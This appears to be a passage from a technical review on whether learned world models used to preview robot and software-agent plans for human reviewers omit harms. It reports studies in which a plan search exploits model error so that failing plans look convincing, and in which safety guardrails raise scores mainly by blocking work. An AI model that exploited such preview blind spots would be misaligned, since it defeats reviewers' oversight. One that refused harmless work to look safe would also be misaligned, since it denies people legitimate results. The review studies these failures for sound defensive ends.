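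MuZero takes this furthest. Its model predicts reward, value and good moves without reconstructing an observation, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this was enough for superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. In Go the reward depends on the final position, and a player doesn't care what happens elsewhere in the room, whereas the owner of a kitchen does. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

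*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much information a narrow training target can lose. The task depended on four slowly changing quantities, which appeared in each image with a much more prominent distraction. A simple readout of the raw image recovered the quantities with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A readout of the latent state recovered them with an R² of only 0.10 when the training target was a single value, compared with 0.765 when the target covered all four. The images contained the information in both cases, so the loss came from the training.

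A model can also keep clutter out of planning without discarding it. *CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the latent state into groups and uses only some of them to predict reward. In two simulated tasks, the researchers changed only the background. The groups not used to predict reward accounted for 79 percent of the resulting change in the latent state in one task and 74 percent in the other. A preview could draw on those groups too. But a new background is a large visual change, and the test doesn't show whether the groups would also register a hairline crack in a vase.

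Planning well and previewing well may conflict, because a reviewer may need visual detail that is unnecessary for planning. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that *LeWorldModel* planned better when trained without a decoder, and suggests that planning often benefits from compact latent states that omit such detail.

### Missing variables and wrong dynamics

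Klassen and colleagues explain why such omissions are harder to notice in learned models. In traditional planning, the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so they knew which variables existed and had to think about the part of the world they were describing. Someone who gives a learned model a goal may not know its variables or much about the situation.

The fourth and fifth of their six ways in which goals turn out incomplete are the two model defects already described. If the variable is missing, a person who foresees the side effect still can't directly tell the planner to avoid it. If wrong dynamics make the side effect look impossible, people may rely on that prediction and leave the side effect out of the goal. Even if they forbid it, the planner may pick a plan that causes it, because the model predicts that the plan won't. For example, forbidding a robot to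 break vases achieves nothing if the model predicts that vases never break, and the preview will show the vases intact.

In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory in the Canadian wilderness and leaks oil on the way, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Planning algorithms can find a route that leaves the animals room to move, or have the truck clean up some of the oil. But the algorithms can do this only because the researchers wrote variables for oil contamination into the model by hand. Without those variables, the preview would show the truck reaching the factory but no oil on the ground.

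A model with good variables and good dynamics can still miss a harm if the rollout is too short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* describes a planner that looked five control steps ahead on simulated manipulation tasks that took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. Even when the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92 to 41 percent as they moved the target from five to twenty steps away. They measured progress toward goals, not damage, but even a perfect five-step rollout can't show a vase that falls at step six. Longer rollouts, however, need more computation and accumulate more errors.

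Finally, the rendering may leave something out. Even a model trained to predict images may get little training signal from most of the image. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model with an error measure that counts only the pixels belonging to the robot or other agent. This helps the model infer which actions the agent took, despite moving backgrounds and camera shake. But training doesn't penalize wrong predictions elsewhere in the frame, so a preview from such a model could show the arm accurately and the table unreliably.

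### Inferring a harm from what the preview shows

A reviewer may recognize a danger that the model doesn't predict. Suppose the preview shows the robot passing two centimeters from a vase without touching it. The reviewer knows that the robot sways a little on this floor, expects it to hit the vase, and rejects the plan.

This is consistent with the inequality, because the model did represent the robot's path and the reviewer's knowledge is part of w. The path and that knowledge can also be much more informative together than separately. If the vase stands behind a curtain and only the reviewer knows about it, a stranger learns nothing about the vase from the predicted path, but the reviewer may be able to tell from it whether the robot will break the vase. So the preview may contain some evidence of the broken vase even though it doesn't show it.

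The formula understates how much a picture can help, because mutual information doesn't account for the effort of calculation. In principle, the motor commands in the plan already determine the path, so an ideal reasoner who knows robots well might learn nothing from a video of it. Real reviewers can't work out the path from motor commands in their heads, so they benefit from a video that shows it.

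Klassen and colleagues discuss making more use of such knowledge by having a planner generate several plans and letting the user choose among them. A user who knows about side effects the model can't represent might then avoid them. A reviewer who sees the half-liter and five-liter mopping plans side by side has more reason to ask about the water than one who sees either plan alone. Klassen and colleagues caution that choosing may sometimes take more effort than people can spare.

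The method works only if the preview shows something connected with the harm and the reviewer knows the connection. For the seepage, the preview meets the first condition if it includes the amount of water. If it shows only the final state of the floor, the reviewer would have to supply all the evidence, and how to weigh that evidence is a question more about the approval decision than about the model.

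### What better models would change

A model that covers more of the world omits fewer harms, and a theorem supports this view. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as equivalent if, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, they give the same results when a planner uses them to update its estimates of future reward. As the set grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until the only one left describes it perfectly and so leaves nothing out.

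Vakalis found the same tendency in a small setting. When the training target contained one, two, three or four independent predictions, the latent state came to include the same number of hidden quantities. So builders can broaden a model by training it to predict more. Klassen and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers put more effort into learning effects of actions beyond those that matter for a particular objective.

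But a model may improve on the usual measures without becoming broader. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a predictor 81 times larger had a lower prediction error, but with five-step rollouts it was not useful for planning any further ahead. In one of Vakalis's tests, a model failed to learn a quantity that could be learned only by following the data over time, and that would have improved the overall prediction score by about 0.3 percent. After Vakalis added a training target for this quantity, the same kind of model learned it with the same data and number of training steps. An event that is rare or barely visible may make an equally small difference to the score, even if it matters a lot to the owner of the floor.

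Broader training also can't recover what no sensor recorded. A model trained on old houses might learn that seepage is common and usefully predict it as a general risk, but it still couldn't distinguish a floor with leaky joints from one that looks the same and has sound joints.

### Rejecting every ambiguous case

A very cautious reviewer could reject a plan whenever the latent state is compatible with harm. This avoids the damage but may also block harmless plans. Mootz and colleagues developed a measure of how many harmless plans it would block.

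Mootz and colleagues start with recorded actions, each labeled as safe or as a hazard, and group similar actions taken in similar latent states into cells. Suppose a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to refuse the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. They prove that such a filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard. It achieves this minimum by refusing every cell that contains a hazard and no others.

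The test used a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner pushed a ball toward a goal. Each episode had a block in a random place. The encoders received camera images, which show the block, and the ball's position and speed, which don't depend on the block. An action consisted of five pushes, and it counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

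Mootz and colleagues compared three latent states. The planner's own, from a world model trained without safety labels, had an overlap of 96 to 97 percent. When they trained the same world model to predict the labels as well, the overlap was 94 to 96 percent. In both cases, rejecting every ambiguous cell would have stopped nearly everything. A small separate encoder that learned only from the labels had an overlap of 44 to 46 percent. These figures depend on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap for the planner's latent state was 84 to 86 percent.

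A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so Mootz and colleagues also trained one as a filter for each latent state. They used conformal calibration to limit the share of hazards each filter accepted to 2 percent. On recorded actions, the filter using the planner's latent state refused 30 percent of the safe actions, the one using the jointly trained latent state refused 32 percent, and the one using the separate encoder refused 16 percent.

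The filter with the planner's latent state accepted about 2 percent of all hazards, as intended, but 15 percent of those that the block caused. To find out why, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. The two latent states in a typical pair were some 80,000 times closer together than those of unrelated hazard scenes. The first filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder got 86 percent of the pairs right.

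Then they let the planner steer the ball with each filter checking its actions. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before goal or contact | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
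| Full information from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns cover the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the wall-contact counts cover all 150. Cautious filtering with the planner's latent state prevented most collisions, but the ball reached only about half as many goals as without a filter. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, but there were more wall contacts than with the other two latent states.

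Blanket caution would probably work less well for a human reviewer than for the filters, which learned where the dangerous regions were from thousands of labeled actions. A reviewer who has never heard of seepage has no such record and can't tell which dry floors are ambiguous. The separate encoder also needs labels, so someone must already have recognized the harm and recorded examples of it. The results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending them to a planner's proposals for future work. The difference matters because a planner's proposals are the result of a search.

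### How search can select unmodeled harms

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, of which 10 would cause a harm that the model doesn't represent, so all 100 previews look fine. Each plan's predicted score is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the 90 harmless plans.

If the harmful plans also have a mean of 0, the top plan is harmful in 10 percent of cases, the same as a plan chosen at random. But unmodeled harms may well go together with better scores. Using more water saves time, and the damage to the boards doesn't count against it. Suppose the mean for the harmful plans is therefore 1. The probability that one of them comes out on top is

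∫ 10 φ(s − 1) Φ(s − 1)⁹ Φ(s)⁹⁰ ds ≈ 0.53

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal score is below s. The terms correspond to one of the ten harmful plans scoring s, the other nine scoring less, and all ninety harmless plans scoring less too. The reviewer sees a harmful plan about half the time, although only a tenth of the candidates are harmful.

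A more thorough search, over 1,000 plans of which 100 are harmful, raises the probability of picking a harmful one to 71 percent. With a better model that leaves only one unmodeled harm among 100 plans, the probability falls to 8 percent, which is still eight times the share of harmful plans among the candidates. If harmful plans tend to score worse, with a mean of −1, the original search picks one only 0.6 percent of the time. So search can also protect against unmodeled harms, for instance when messy plans also tend to be slow.

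Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed a related effect in existing world models. Their planners revised a plan over many rounds to lower its predicted cost, and the researchers carried out the current plan after every round. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

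A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans that score well through model error. Tian and colleagues measured this by carrying out 50 of the candidate plans in a round. After 10 rounds, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44 percent did.

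The failing plans also looked convincing, and a reviewer watching the predicted rollout would have seen the agent reach its goal. In this task, the predicted final state of all but one failing plan was as close to the training data as a real camera frame would be. The predicted cost barely helped distinguish failing plans from successful ones.

Much of the trouble came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model's prediction error looked normal, and the planner exploited the mismatch with actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39 to 82 percent. The effect was also small in six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tested, where the final plan failed on at most 8 percent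 of the problems solved earlier. These failures were missed goals, not side effects, so they support the mechanism in the 100-plan example but not its particular numbers.

Tian and colleagues found a partial remedy that doesn't change the world model. A small network estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimate. This raised success in the wall task from 39 to 76 percent. It works when a plan's actions are inconsistent with its own rollout, as with the oversized actions. The five-liter mopping plan would probably avoid the penalty, because the mop's movements are consistent with a rollout in which the floor ends up clean and dry.

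## Testing which harms a world model can predict

Before anyone relies on a preview, a builder can test whether the world model predicts a particular harm. The test needs recordings in which the harm happened and similar recordings in which it did not. The builder checks whether the harm is detectable from the latent state while it is happening, then whether a rollout predicts it beforehand, and then whether the prediction changes correctly when the plan changes. The latent state comes first because a rollout is unlikely to predict a harm that isn't detectable there even while it is happening.

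### Listing and labeling the harms

Testing starts with a list of harms, each defined precisely enough that two people would label the same recording the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with a real robot arm, wax in a pan counted as overheated above 72°C, and rice counted as spilled once more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. For the old kitchen, "more than 20 percent moisture in the boards a day after mopping" would work, but "damage to the floor" would be too vague.

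Labeling may require an instrument that the finished robot won't have. Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera to label the wax recordings automatically, although one of the world models they tested received only color images. To label seepage, someone would have to put moisture meters under the boards during the tests, even if the robot later works with only a camera.

The recordings also need harmless cases that look like harmful ones. In the rice experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle in a pouring motion 650 times, and the bottle was empty in half of these recordings. Without the empty-bottle recordings, a model could score well by treating every steep tilt as a spill.

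Harmful examples can be hard to get. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for agents that operate phones. The model describes the next screen in words and labels the proposed action safe or unsafe. Yu and colleagues considered it technically, ethically and legally infeasible to record risky phone use on a large scale. So they collected a small set by hand, including unauthorized payments and malicious comments, and had a language model write ten safe and ten unsafe interactions for each of 100 popular apps.

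In one of these written examples, the task is to buy a white T-shirt, and clicking checkout is labeled unsafe because it leads to an unauthorized payment. Another builder might label the same click safe, since the user asked for the purchase. A score based on such labels partly measures agreement with whoever wrote them. Staging a hazard with props, as in the Veo study, takes more work but produces labels that describe real events.

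### Checking the latent state

In the wax experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Kim and colleagues trained world models on 180 recordings in which a person lifted the pan by remote control. One model received only color images, and another also received infrared images. For each model, they trained a safety filter that could override the robot's default behavior of leaving the pan on the heat. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The filter with color images alone failed to lift it in 85 percent of the trials.

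A color image can show that some of the wax has melted, but not the temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the latent state doesn't show whether the harm is happening now.

Their test for such a gap estimates the mutual information between the observation y and the safety label L. Computing this directly from images is difficult, so they train a linear probe on the encoder's output to estimate the probability of each label. The probe gives a lower bound:

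I(L; y) ≥ H(L) − C

Here C is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q over held-out cases, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that is always certain and right has C = 0, so the bound equals the uncertainty H(L). A probe that always predicts the overall rate of overheating has C = H(L), so the bound is zero. The table gives the bound as a share of H(L).

| Observation | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: probe accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed | Rice: probe accuracy |
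|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

For color images of wax, the probe's accuracy was 87 percent, but a probe can reach a high accuracy and still miss much of the overheating if most images are safe. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The mutual-information score separates color from infrared more clearly than either kind of accuracy does.

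The exact wax scores are somewhat uncertain because they come from only four recordings. Kim and colleagues used 40 recordings that were new to the encoders and kept a tenth of them for the final evaluation. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe may fail to detect something that a more powerful classifier could.

A low score also doesn't show whether the problem is in the camera or the encoder. To find out, a builder could train a larger classifier directly on the raw images. If it does much better than the probe, the information is in the images, and the encoder has either dropped it or stored it in a form that the probe can't read. If the classifier also scores poorly, the camera probably didn't record the information.

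### Checking the rollouts

The rice experiment has almost no estimation gap, because a color camera can capture grains on the plate. But the bottle is opaque, so the camera's images don't show whether tipping it will spill anything. This is a prediction gap, meaning a model can detect the harm once it has happened but can't predict it from the available observations.

Kim and colleagues had the robot tip a filled bottle in 50 trials. Before each action chunk (a short sequence of movements), the world model produced a rollout and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill. With color images alone, the estimate was below 20 percent for more than half of the chunks that then caused a spill. With color images and a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the estimate was that low for only one chunk that caused a spill.

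In the latent-state test, the touch sensor removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled, and adding it to the color camera raised the score only from 0.962 to 0.968. The sensor can still help tell a full bottle from an empty one before the robot pours, but a builder who relied on this test alone might have left it out.

The rollout test measures prediction directly. The world model receives three steps of real observations from a held-out recording and the actions that followed, then predicts the following states without further observations, up to a total of 16 steps. A classifier evaluates the predicted states, and the builder compares its output with what happened.

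| World model | Harm predicted and real | Harm predicted but not real | Harm missed | No harm predicted, none real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, color | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| Wax, color and infrared | 8.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 89.6% |
| Rice, color | 23.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 75.0% |
| Rice, color and touch | 23.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 75.2% |

For wax, the two models missed about the same share of real overheating, roughly one case in five. But only 36 percent of the color-only model's overheating predictions were correct, compared with 95 percent for the model with infrared. Kim and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.899 for the color-only model, but this score measures how well the model identifies safe outcomes. For identifying overheating, the same figures give an F1 of about 0.50.

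One false alarm helps explain why the color-only filter left the pan on the heat. For a recording of the robot lifting the pan, the color-only model predicted the visible movement well but wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. In such rollouts, lifting the pan doesn't prevent overheating, so a filter trained on them is unlikely to learn to lift it. A reviewer would see a convincing video of the pan going up, with no sign that the predicted temperature was wrong.

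Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation with a vehicle on a hot surface. In the color images, the vehicle looked burnt only after it had left the surface. The filter trained on these images learned to stop on the hot surface, where no damage was visible but the vehicle kept overheating. The filter trained on infrared images learned to accelerate off the surface.

The rice figures show how an average can hide a prediction gap. Both models missed about 6 percent of the spills in the held-out recordings, yet in the robot trials the color-only model rated more than half of the spill-causing chunks as unlikely to spill. One likely reason is that the recordings contain many easy cases, such as rollouts that start with rice already visible. Kim and colleagues found that when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time. A builder with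 only one model could separately score the rollouts that begin before any harm is visible.

### Two repairs and their costs

The obvious fix is to add the missing sensor to the robot. Kim and colleagues also tried two methods that let the robot work with only a color camera.

To address the estimation gap, they used infrared images only during training. The new world model received color images but had to reconstruct both the color and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. In the latent-state test, color images still removed only 15 percent of the uncertainty about overheating, because the extra training can't add temperature information to a picture. The model instead improved at predicting what lifting does, with an F1 score of 0.943 in the rollout test.

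The filter that had infrared images only during training timed its interventions poorly. Wax counted as overheated when its brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The filter that had infrared only in training intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so it often interrupted heating that was still safe. A preview from a model trained this way might correctly show which of two plans is safer but be wrong about how close either one comes to causing harm.

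To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and calibrated the threshold for stopping the robot. They applied conformal calibration to 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12 percent. The robot had to stop when the predicted probability of a spill reached 2 percent with the color-only model, or 24 percent with the model that included touch.

Both systems then spilled rice in 14 percent of 50 trials with a filled bottle, which is consistent with the target. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the system with touch allowed 60 percent of the pours, but the color-only system allowed 18 percent. Like the maze filters that Mootz and colleagues tested, the color-only system made up for missing information by refusing many safe actions. Calibration also doesn't change the rollout, so a preview that left out the spill before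 calibration would still leave it out.

### Changing the action

A model can have a low prediction error and still be wrong about consequences, because most of the world stays the same from one moment to the next. *ScratchWorld* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how the state of a program changes, includes a baseline that copies the old state. Over long sequences, it gets 91.4 percent of the fields right, but none of the fields that changed. Likewise, a model that predicts no change in a kitchen will be right about the walls, the ceiling and most of the furniture.

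Uniform training data can also hide errors. If a robot has always mopped with half a liter of water, the model can predict the state of the floor accurately without learning how the amount of water affects it. The model will do well in tests on similar recordings, but its predictions may be wrong when the planner considers a plan that uses five liters.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a measure of whether a model predicts the effect of a changed action. They start a simulator in state s and run a sequence of actions. They then return to s, change the first action u by a small amount δ, and run the sequence again with the other actions unchanged. For a single step, the true effect of the change is

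Δ = F(s, u + δ) − F(s, u)

where F is the simulator's response. The world model makes the same two predictions, and their difference is the predicted effect Δ̂. The action-perturbation score is

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

If a stronger push moves a cube two centimeters farther and the model predicts one and a half, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the predicted effect is exactly right, and a model that ignores the change scores 1. Gaggar and colleagues found that scores above 1, which are worse than ignoring the change, usually come from predicted effects that are much too large. The measure compares differences, so any constant error in the predicted position cancels out.

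Gaggar and colleagues weight each case by the size of its true effect when they average over many cases. The average then equals the total error divided by the total true effect, so large movements count most. A small but harmful effect, such as a hairline crack in a vase, would hardly change the average. Separate scores for each object or variable would make such an effect easier to see.

Gaggar and colleagues used the measure to compare three kinds of training data. They retrained only the dynamics of an existing world model, TD-MPC2, with 100,000 interactions each time. One set covered the workspace in a uniform grid, another contained expert demonstrations, and the third contained similar demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The test tasks were pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into the side of a box, with 34,400 comparisons for each. The table gives the results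 at five steps for the largest action change they tried. Lower is better for both measures.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 0.135 | 2.32 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.69 | 0.154 | 1.40 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.58 | 0.120 | 0.73 |

Adding noise improved the AP score by about 16 percent for pushing and 48 percent for the peg. Such improvements may not show up in the state error. The clearest example is the one-step results for the peg, where adding noise raised the AP score from 0.64 to 0.89 but left the state error at 0.025.

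Training with noise didn't help everywhere. On the push task, it worsened the one-step score from 0.79 to 1.36. At ten steps on the peg task, the model trained with noise was still the best of the three, but its score of 1.36 was worse than the score for ignoring the change. A reviewer's comparison between the previews of two similar plans may therefore become unreliable after only a few steps.

The measure requires returning to exactly the same starting state, so Gaggar and colleagues could use it only in simulation. It also covers only the quantities that someone chose to read from the latent state. They used a linear probe to read seven numbers, which gave the positions of the robot's hand and the object and the state of the gripper, so a scratch on the table would not affect the score.

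In the old kitchen, a builder could pour half a liter of water on one section of floor and five liters on a similar section, then compare the readings from moisture meters under the boards. The builder would also need a probe that estimates this moisture from the latent state. If the probe predicted the same moisture for both plans, the AP score for moisture would be 1.

### Side effects of clicks and commands

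Software agents can cause harm that doesn't show on the screen. *Computer-Using World Model* predicts visible changes such as menus and dialogs, but a command may also alter a database, a file or another user's account. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that each call to an external tool changes hidden state that the agent can't observe directly.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) tested whether language models can predict such hidden changes. Its test system is built on ServiceNow, a platform for managing things like support requests, user accounts and equipment. The system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which run automatically under certain conditions. In one example, an agent assigns a user a laptop or similar asset, which brings the user's total above three. One workflow then lowers the user's security clearance, and another removes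 any assets that require a higher clearance. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

In the prediction test, Gupta and colleagues gave each model one to five actions and asked it to predict every resulting database change. A predicted change counted only if the table, column, old value and new value were all correct. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes in the predicted and real lists combined.

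On average, GPT-5.1 scored 18 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22 percent. None of the models predicted the complete set of changes after a single action. They got the complete set right in 5 to 9 percent of cases, averaged over sequences of one to five actions. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. The models often missed side effects, such as an update to a separate table of metrics when someone creates an incident report.

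These models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The scoring is also strict, counting "0" as an error where the database has "False". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the zero for single actions may be partly due to missing information about the initial state. A model also can't deduce a company's private rules from general knowledge, and these models had no training on this system. The results therefore show the danger of using a general model to preview an unfamiliar system, more than a limit on what a specialized model could learn.

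Gupta and colleagues also gave agents 50 tasks to carry out. With ordinary tool responses, GPT-5.1 completed 22 percent of them, but only 2 percent without breaking a constraint. With a log of the actual database changes after each action, it completed 32 percent, and 14 percent without a violation. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 had to find the violated rule and the responsible action in a recorded sequence. It succeeded in 4 percent of cases with tool responses and 42 percent with the log, so it failed more often than not even with a complete list of changes.

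*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests phone world models on pairs of situations with the same screen and the same next action but different outcomes. For instance, the agent may search for a file in both situations but have moved it elsewhere beforehand in only one. In other pairs, the situations differ in the contents of the clipboard, the order of a playlist or the time left on a timer. The 800 pairs come from real Android apps, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly.

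Two world models that received only the screen and the action got no pairs right, which follows from the argument about identical latent states because each model makes one prediction from each input. With the full history of earlier screens and actions, they got 46 and 51 percent of the clipboard pairs right but at most 14 percent of any other kind. Given the correct hidden state, they scored between 84 and 100 percent. A small additional model that estimated the hidden state from the history brought both to about 80 percent overall. So the history often contained the missing information, but the world models could not reliably use it without the additional model. Without that model, a preview could show an agent pasting a harmless address into a message when the clipboard contains a password.

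Other tests use labeled safety violations. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recordings of office and household tasks. The models had to predict whether the next action, or one several steps later, would break a safety rule. Because most actions were harmless, a model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many violations. Several models caught a much smaller share of violations when predicting beyond the next action.

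Zhao and colleagues also ran a control on a guardrail that can block an agent's actions based on predicted risks. With real predictions, the guardrail raised one agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, the score was even higher, at about 88.6. With inverted predictions it reached 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can evidently become safer by getting less done, so a builder can't infer from a better safety score that the world model predicts harms. Repeating the test with scrambled predictions helps show whether the improvement comes from predicting harms or from getting less done.

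Software has a large advantage for testing because a builder can often save a machine's state and restore it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran candidate actions in a virtual machine, recorded the real screenshots and restored the machine after each trial. Fewer than 1 percent of the states they compared differed between the trial and the later live run. A builder could run a command in a copy of a machine in the same way, list every file and record that changed, and compare the list with the preview. The copy would have to be cut off from the outside world, because restoring a machine doesn't undo sending an email.

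Nguyen and colleagues measured task success rather than side effects. When agents already had a tutorial for the task, seeing real future screenshots hardly helped. The strongest model succeeded on 71.0 percent of tasks without the screenshots and 70.1 to 72.3 percent with them. The main obstacle was that the model choosing between actions often failed to recognize progress or success. A perfect prediction of the screen may therefore add little if the person or model judging it can't interpret it, and it would still leave out changes that don't appear on the screen.

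### Harms that nobody listed

All of these tests depend on someone choosing what to look for. Kim and colleagues knew that overheated wax and spilled rice mattered, so they could label examples. *SafePred* (2026) describes a system that predicts risks for computer-use agents and reports a similar dependence. Its failure analysis found that the effectiveness of such a system depends on how good its reasoning and safety policy are.

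Complete logs loosen this requirement somewhat. The database records in *World of Workflows* can reveal a change that nobody had thought of as a possible harm. A builder who sees that an action lowers users' security clearance can add that change to the list of harms. But someone still has to decide which changes are harmful and which tables to record. *World of Workflows* leaves out many system tables because a single action could cause hundreds of changes in them.

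A house keeps no such log, so the mopping robot's builder would have to think of seepage without one.

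## Warning the reviewer when a prediction is unreliable

A preview can include a warning that the world model has little experience with the situation or the plan. This warning doesn't require anyone to have listed the harm beforehand. For example, if a mopping robot has learned almost entirely on tile, its first wooden floor may trigger a warning even though the builder never considered what water does to wood.

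*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives evidence that prediction errors concentrate where training data is thin. Hansen and Wang trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes the image and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is still refining it, and the third compares predictions that start from different random noise. Over 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the rollout's error. Because these correlations pool all the tasks, they may reflect how well the signals identify hard-to-predict tasks more than how well they identify the riskier of two plans in the same kitchen.

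A reviewer can catch some errors without a reliability score. For example, a learned world model may respond to a maze it has never seen by putting the agent and the goal in the right places but drawing the walls of a maze from its training data. The reviewer can spot this by comparing the start of the preview with the live camera image.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a video

A warning can also show which part of a preview to distrust. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) add a small network to a video model of a robot arm. For each small patch of the predicted video, the network estimates the probability that the error will stay below a chosen limit. The training favors probabilities that match real frequencies, so about 70 percent of the patches given a 70 percent probability should have errors below the limit. A decoder turns the estimates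 into a heatmap that shows the least trustworthy areas in red.

In one predicted video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper as it reached for a pot, and the heatmap marked the object red. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories in a toy kitchen with unfamiliar lighting, clutter or objects, and they show examples in which the red areas match the errors. But on ordinary test videos, the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.373 for one version of the method and −0.172 for a more flexible one, so the heatmap is only a rough guide to where a prediction is wrong.

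*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) produces a similar map without any examples of prediction errors. Its network learns from real transitions which latent states can follow the current one, then estimates how far each patch of a predicted state would have to move to become plausible. In two simulated navigation tasks, it rated a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a correct one up to 80 percent of the time. In long rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the patches accounted for more than 80 percent of the total error.

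Neither map would mark the seepage, because the predicted dry surface is accurate.

### Disagreement between predictors

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter that steers a robot away from futures its world model can't predict reliably. UNISafe works without a human reviewer, but a preview could display its uncertainty score.

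UNISafe leaves the trained world model unchanged and adds an ensemble, a group of five or ten small networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions become similar where recordings are plentiful but tend to differ where recordings are scarce, because there is little data to bring them together.

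Each network k predicts a normal distribution pₖ, whose width represents chance in the world. With K networks, the disagreement is

u = H₂(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H₂(pₖ)

where p̄ is the average of the K distributions and H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average spread of the individual networks removes the uncertainty they attribute to chance. The remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty.

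Suppose two networks predict how long a floor takes to dry. If both predict 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, u is zero. If one predicts 10 minutes and the other 14, with the same standard deviation, u is 0.38, and it approaches 0.69 as the predictions move further apart. If the standard deviation is 8 minutes instead, the gap between 10 and 14 gives a u of only 0.03, because both networks model the drying time as largely random. A u of zero shows only that the networks agree, and both may be wrong.

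The ensemble evaluates the step between two latent states because the predicted state alone can look normal. In a simulated driving task, the training data never showed a car entering one dangerous region. When a plan led there, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the final image looked ordinary. In a related test, a filter that checked only whether predicted states were unusual recognized 56 percent of unsafe states, while the ensemble recognized 95 percent.

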